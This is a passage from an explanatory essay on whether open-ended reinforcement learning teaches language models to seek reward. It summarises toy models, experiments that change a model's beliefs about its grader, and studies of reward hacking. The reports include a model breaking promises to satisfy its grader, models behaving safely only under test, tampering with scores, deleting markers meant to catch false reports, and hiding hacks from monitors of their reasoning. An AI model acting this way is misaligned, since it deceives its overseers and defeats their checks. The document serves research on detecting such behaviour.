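| Learning critic with a validator | Those with a fault that the critic finds and the validator confirms | Good solutions that the validator wrongly rejects |
| Appeals, archive and audits (untested as a whole) | Cheating on impossible tasks, repeats of known tricks and some new ones | Solutions that resemble past tricks, unless an appeal succeeds |
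| Delayed payment | Those whose harm shows before the agent is paid | Solutions whose benefits appear only after that |
| Penalty on written reasoning | None in Google's run, where the model only mentioned them less | Few directly, but people lose evidence for recognising them |

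## Does open-ended training teach a general habit of seeking reward?

An operator who catches the maintenance agent staging a repair can penalise that trick. But training may also teach the agent a more general habit of working out what earns reward in each setting and doing it. Penalising one exploit would leave this habit in place.

Suppose the operator trains the agent in 300 simulated buildings, each with its own judge. One judge favours long reports, another counts replaced parts, and a third checks the humidity. Looking for signs of how the judge scores repairs helps in every building, while skill with pipes helps only where there are pipes. Looking for these signs helps even more when the instructions are vague, because the agent can't work out from "fix anything worth fixing" which repairs will be rewarded. An open-ended reward has to cover many loosely described tasks, so it may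 be especially likely to teach the agent to look for how it is being scored.

Researchers call this habit reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (the program or model that scores its output) rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model that has learned to mark every difficult test as "skip" is hacking even if it has no concept of a grader, while a reward-seeker may do honest work as long as it believes honest work scores well.

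### Why variety might favour the habit

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post, uses a simple mathematical model to work out when training should produce a reward-seeker. Each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or does not. In each environment, three quantities matter:

- *p* is the probability that the agent reasons about reward.
- *s*, the reward-seeking skill, is its average reward when it does.
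- *l*, the local skill, is its average reward when it relies on habits suited to that environment.

The expected reward is then

p × s + (1 − p) × l.

Training raises *p* while *s* exceeds *l*. It also improves each skill in proportion to how often the agent uses it, and either skill can eventually earn full reward. Because *p* starts very small, the agent mostly practices the local skill, which may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common. In a single environment, reward-seeking comes to dominate if *s* starts well above *l* and the local skill is slow to learn, or if the agent improves at reward-seeking unusually fast.

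Adding environments changes this if the habit of thinking about reward carries over from one to another and local skills do not. In a simplified case with invented numbers, reward-seeking earns 0.2 more than local habits for 500 units of training time, after which the local skills catch up. The habit carries over fully among *n* environments, so the log-odds of reward-seeking, log[p/(1 − p)], rise at a rate of

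n × p(1 − p) × 0.2.

| Environments | Final share of reward-seeking attempts, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Starting from 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 12 | 99% | 0.01% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 7% |
| 120 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Training can reinforce the habit of seeking reward only when the agent shows it, so the habit grows very slowly at first and then suddenly. If it starts out ten times rarer, it needs about ten times as many environments to become dominant. The simulations in *Physics of RL* show a similar pattern, with the number of environments needed plotted against the starting probability forming roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

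The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that practising a task one way never helps with doing it the other way. One reader objected that the model leaves out the training needed to learn reward-seeking. If reward-seeking works only by drawing on local skill, an agent might do better to develop just that skill. The same reader noted that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks. Variety should therefore favour any broadly useful skill, including the ones a designer hopes for, and the model doesn't show that reward-seeking would be favoured over them.

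A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits change under selection. If training copied attempts in proportion to their reward, the equation would give

change in the trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward.

Suppose 20% of attempts include reasoning about the grader and receive an average reward of 0.6, while the rest average 0.4. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032 and the overall average reward is 0.44, so the share rises by 0.032 / 0.44, or about 7 points, to 27%. The reasoning spreads even though the reward function doesn't refer to the grader, and even if the reasoning only happens to accompany better work. In a simulation where the researchers built in such a correlation, the equation closely tracked how common the trait was.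 A trait that appeared in no attempts could not spread.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general way to measure these pressures. It replaces verbal arguments about which traits training favours with quantities that researchers can compare and test on real training runs.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

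A reward-seeker and a model that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues change the model's beliefs about the grader. They train the model further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbooks that treat the new belief as fact, because a capable model may disbelieve a claim in its prompt or recognise that it is being tested.

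Teaching the model about the grader alone gave misleading results. A model that learned that the grader liked a certain style of code might infer that users liked it too, and adopt the style to please them. The researchers therefore make two copies of each model and set the grader against another authority:

1. The first copy learns that the grader prefers one style, such as single quotation marks, and that users prefer the opposite.
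2. The second copy learns the reverse.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses single quotation marks.

If the first copy uses them more often, the model is siding with the grader. The other authorities were the company's leadership and a fictional European regulation, which was a control expected to have little effect.

The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the extra training was too weak to reverse that tendency. The method also picked out models that Redwood Research had trained to hack their rewards. For one style of code, the average shift towards the grader was 86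 percentage points in a hacking version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points in the hacking version and 2 in the original.

### Later training sided more with the grader

Højmark and colleagues then tested four checkpoints, copies saved at different stages of training, from a run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant only to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of authorities and three features of code style, then tested the retrained models on 14 sets of coding tasks.

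On average, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities. Preferences among users, leadership and the regulation changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to anything it read about authorities. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two.

Style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. The model needed a certain editing tool to finish its task but had to promise a supervisor not to use it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

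| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | When the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so an ordinary honesty test might have made the extra training look like an improvement. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator.

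Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable substitute for this test. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both openly discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts. However, OpenAI has found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a scenario is set up as this kind of training progressed.

This is strong evidence about one run, but the effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The o3 study also doesn't directly test the prediction about variety, because it compared stages of training, not more and less varied training.

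### How far the habit spreads

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, approaches the question from the other side, by training language models in environments with deliberate flaws and observing what else they learn. Each of its four "vulnerability games" has a different loophole, and nobody tells the model to use it:

- In one, the model can earn reward by behaving safely only when the situation looks like a test.
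- In another, it assesses its own answers and can gain by overstating how likely they are to be right.
- A third scores text with an automatic measure that the model can raise by copying.
- The last leaves the field containing the score open to editing, which allows reward tampering.

The models often found the loopholes. In some cases, their ordinary performance held steady or improved while the exploit became more common, so a developer who watched only performance would have missed the problem. Some exploits carried over to other games, but in limited ways. Exploits also spread to other models trained on the exploiting model's outputs. In several cases, exploits learned through reinforcement learning were harder to remove than those learned through imitation.

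An Anthropic experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, also fits the idea that reward seeking spreads only to a limited extent. They trained a version of Claude, "Hacker Opus", on the worst environments they could find. It cheated on many kinds of graded task but was no worse than the ordinary model on tasks that did not involve hacking or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to do such things by announcing that they would grade its response and making the grader clearly visible. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* likewise trained two open models on a large and varied set of hackable coding tasks and found reward hacking without egregious misalignment.

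If a model seeks reward only on graded tasks, that is reassuring when most of its work is ungraded. It is less reassuring for an agent like the one in the data centre if the agent's open-ended reward stays on while it works, because every task is then graded.

Some of the newest models cheat very little. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test of 25 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan, in which GPT-6.2 Astra hacked its reward 0.8% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each did so 4.1% of the time. Models from several other companies had rates above 10%. A low rate could mean that a model cares about the task, or that it has learned that graders now penalise cheating. Changing the model's beliefs might distinguish these explanations, but counting hacks cannot.

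### What carries over to novelty rewards

None of these studies trained a model on a reward for novelty, so they offer no direct evidence that such a reward teaches reward-seeking. What we can infer from them depends on the kind of agent. A small network that collects visit-count bonuses in a maze has no concept of a grader, so it cannot be a reward-seeker in this sense, even if it behaves oddly. Large language models can be reward-seekers, and they are also the systems for which designers use LLM judges of novelty and interest.

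*Physics of RL* gives two conditions that favour reward-seeking, and both are likely to hold in open-ended training. When the criterion is as vague as "interesting", an agent that works out what the judge likes should have an early advantage over one that just does the task. And an agent that trains on many kinds of problem with the same sort of judge can carry the habit of working out what the judge likes from one kind to the next.

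Rewarding novelty might strengthen the effect. Each particular trick stops earning reward once it is no longer new. This protects well against an agent that repeats itself, but the strategy of finding out what the judge will count as new keeps working. A novelty reward could therefore weaken the local habits that compete with reward-seeking. It could equally favour real skill at finding problems, which also carries over from task to task. Researchers could test this by training copies of one model for the same length of time with and without a novelty reward, then measuring both with Højmark and colleagues' method.

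Reward-seeking also need not lead to bad behaviour. *Physics of RL* points out that a reward-seeker might behave well in a new situation if it asks what a good grader would reward there. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes wanting a high score on the current task as only one of several related motivations that training could favour, with different risks.

### The dispute over open-ended systems

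In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman describe the safety problem as a tension between control and creativity. Open-ended search is valuable because it can find things nobody directed it to find, so restrictions tight enough to make it predictable may also prevent those discoveries. They treat steering this creativity productively and predictably as an open research problem, not as a reason to avoid such systems.

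Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI is impossible without open-endedness, because a system has to keep producing new knowledge to go beyond what people already know. They accept that open-endedness brings risks but think people can guide the process. Their definition allows for this guidance because it requires the system to produce things that an observer can learn from as well as be surprised by.

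In 2025, Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues replied with a position paper, *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (since revised). They argue that a system that keeps changing and building on its own results is hard to keep aligned, predictable and under control, so safety has to come before deployment.

All three groups want both discovery and safety, but they disagree about whether the lack of a fixed objective makes a system's behaviour harder to predict. Sheth and colleagues think it does, because testing the system today may reveal little about what it will pursue later. Ecoffet and colleagues regard some unpredictability as unavoidable if a system is to be creative. Hughes and colleagues think people who keep learning from a system may still understand it, even if it becomes unpredictable to those who stop paying attention.

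A fixed objective makes a system's behaviour predictable only if people know what the system has learned to pursue. AlphaGo's reward matched the intended objective, so people could predict that it would try to win, even though they couldn't predict its moves. The boat-racing agent also had a fixed reward, but its designers predicted the wrong behaviour. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a score to raise when it deleted the markers that were supposed to catch its false reports. In the o3 run, a late checkpoint's honesty depended on a belief that no ordinary test would have varied.

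Even so, Sheth and colleagues have the stronger argument about systems that act in the world. People may be able to understand a result after studying it but not predict it in time to intervene. An agent may loosen a pipe long before an engineer has read its logs. This matters less for a system that produces proofs or designs, because people can check them before using them.

### Rewards that depend on the learner's internal state

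In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes focuses more on what a reward function can observe. Most rewards depend only on an agent's outward behaviour and its effects, but curiosity rewards also depend on the agent's internal state. If two agents walk down the same corridor and see the same screen, only the one whose forward model predicted the screen badly earns a bonus.

Byrnes argues that rewards based only on outward behaviour tend to teach agents to avoid getting caught. A reward that also responded to what the agent was thinking might avoid this. Byrnes bases this idea on human social instinct, which can make people feel guilty about things that nobody else will discover. Byrnes concludes that researchers should study how to design such rewards, but does not claim to have one that works.

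Curiosity bonuses show that a reward can depend on an agent's internal state, but they respond only to how well the agent predicts. A curious maintenance agent gets the same bonus for a surprising drip whether it found the leak or caused it. To distinguish finding from causing, the reward would have to respond to the agent's intentions, which nobody yet knows how to read reliably. An agent might also learn to hide its intentions, as the model in Google's training run did when a penalty on its written reasoning led it to mention fewer of its hacks.
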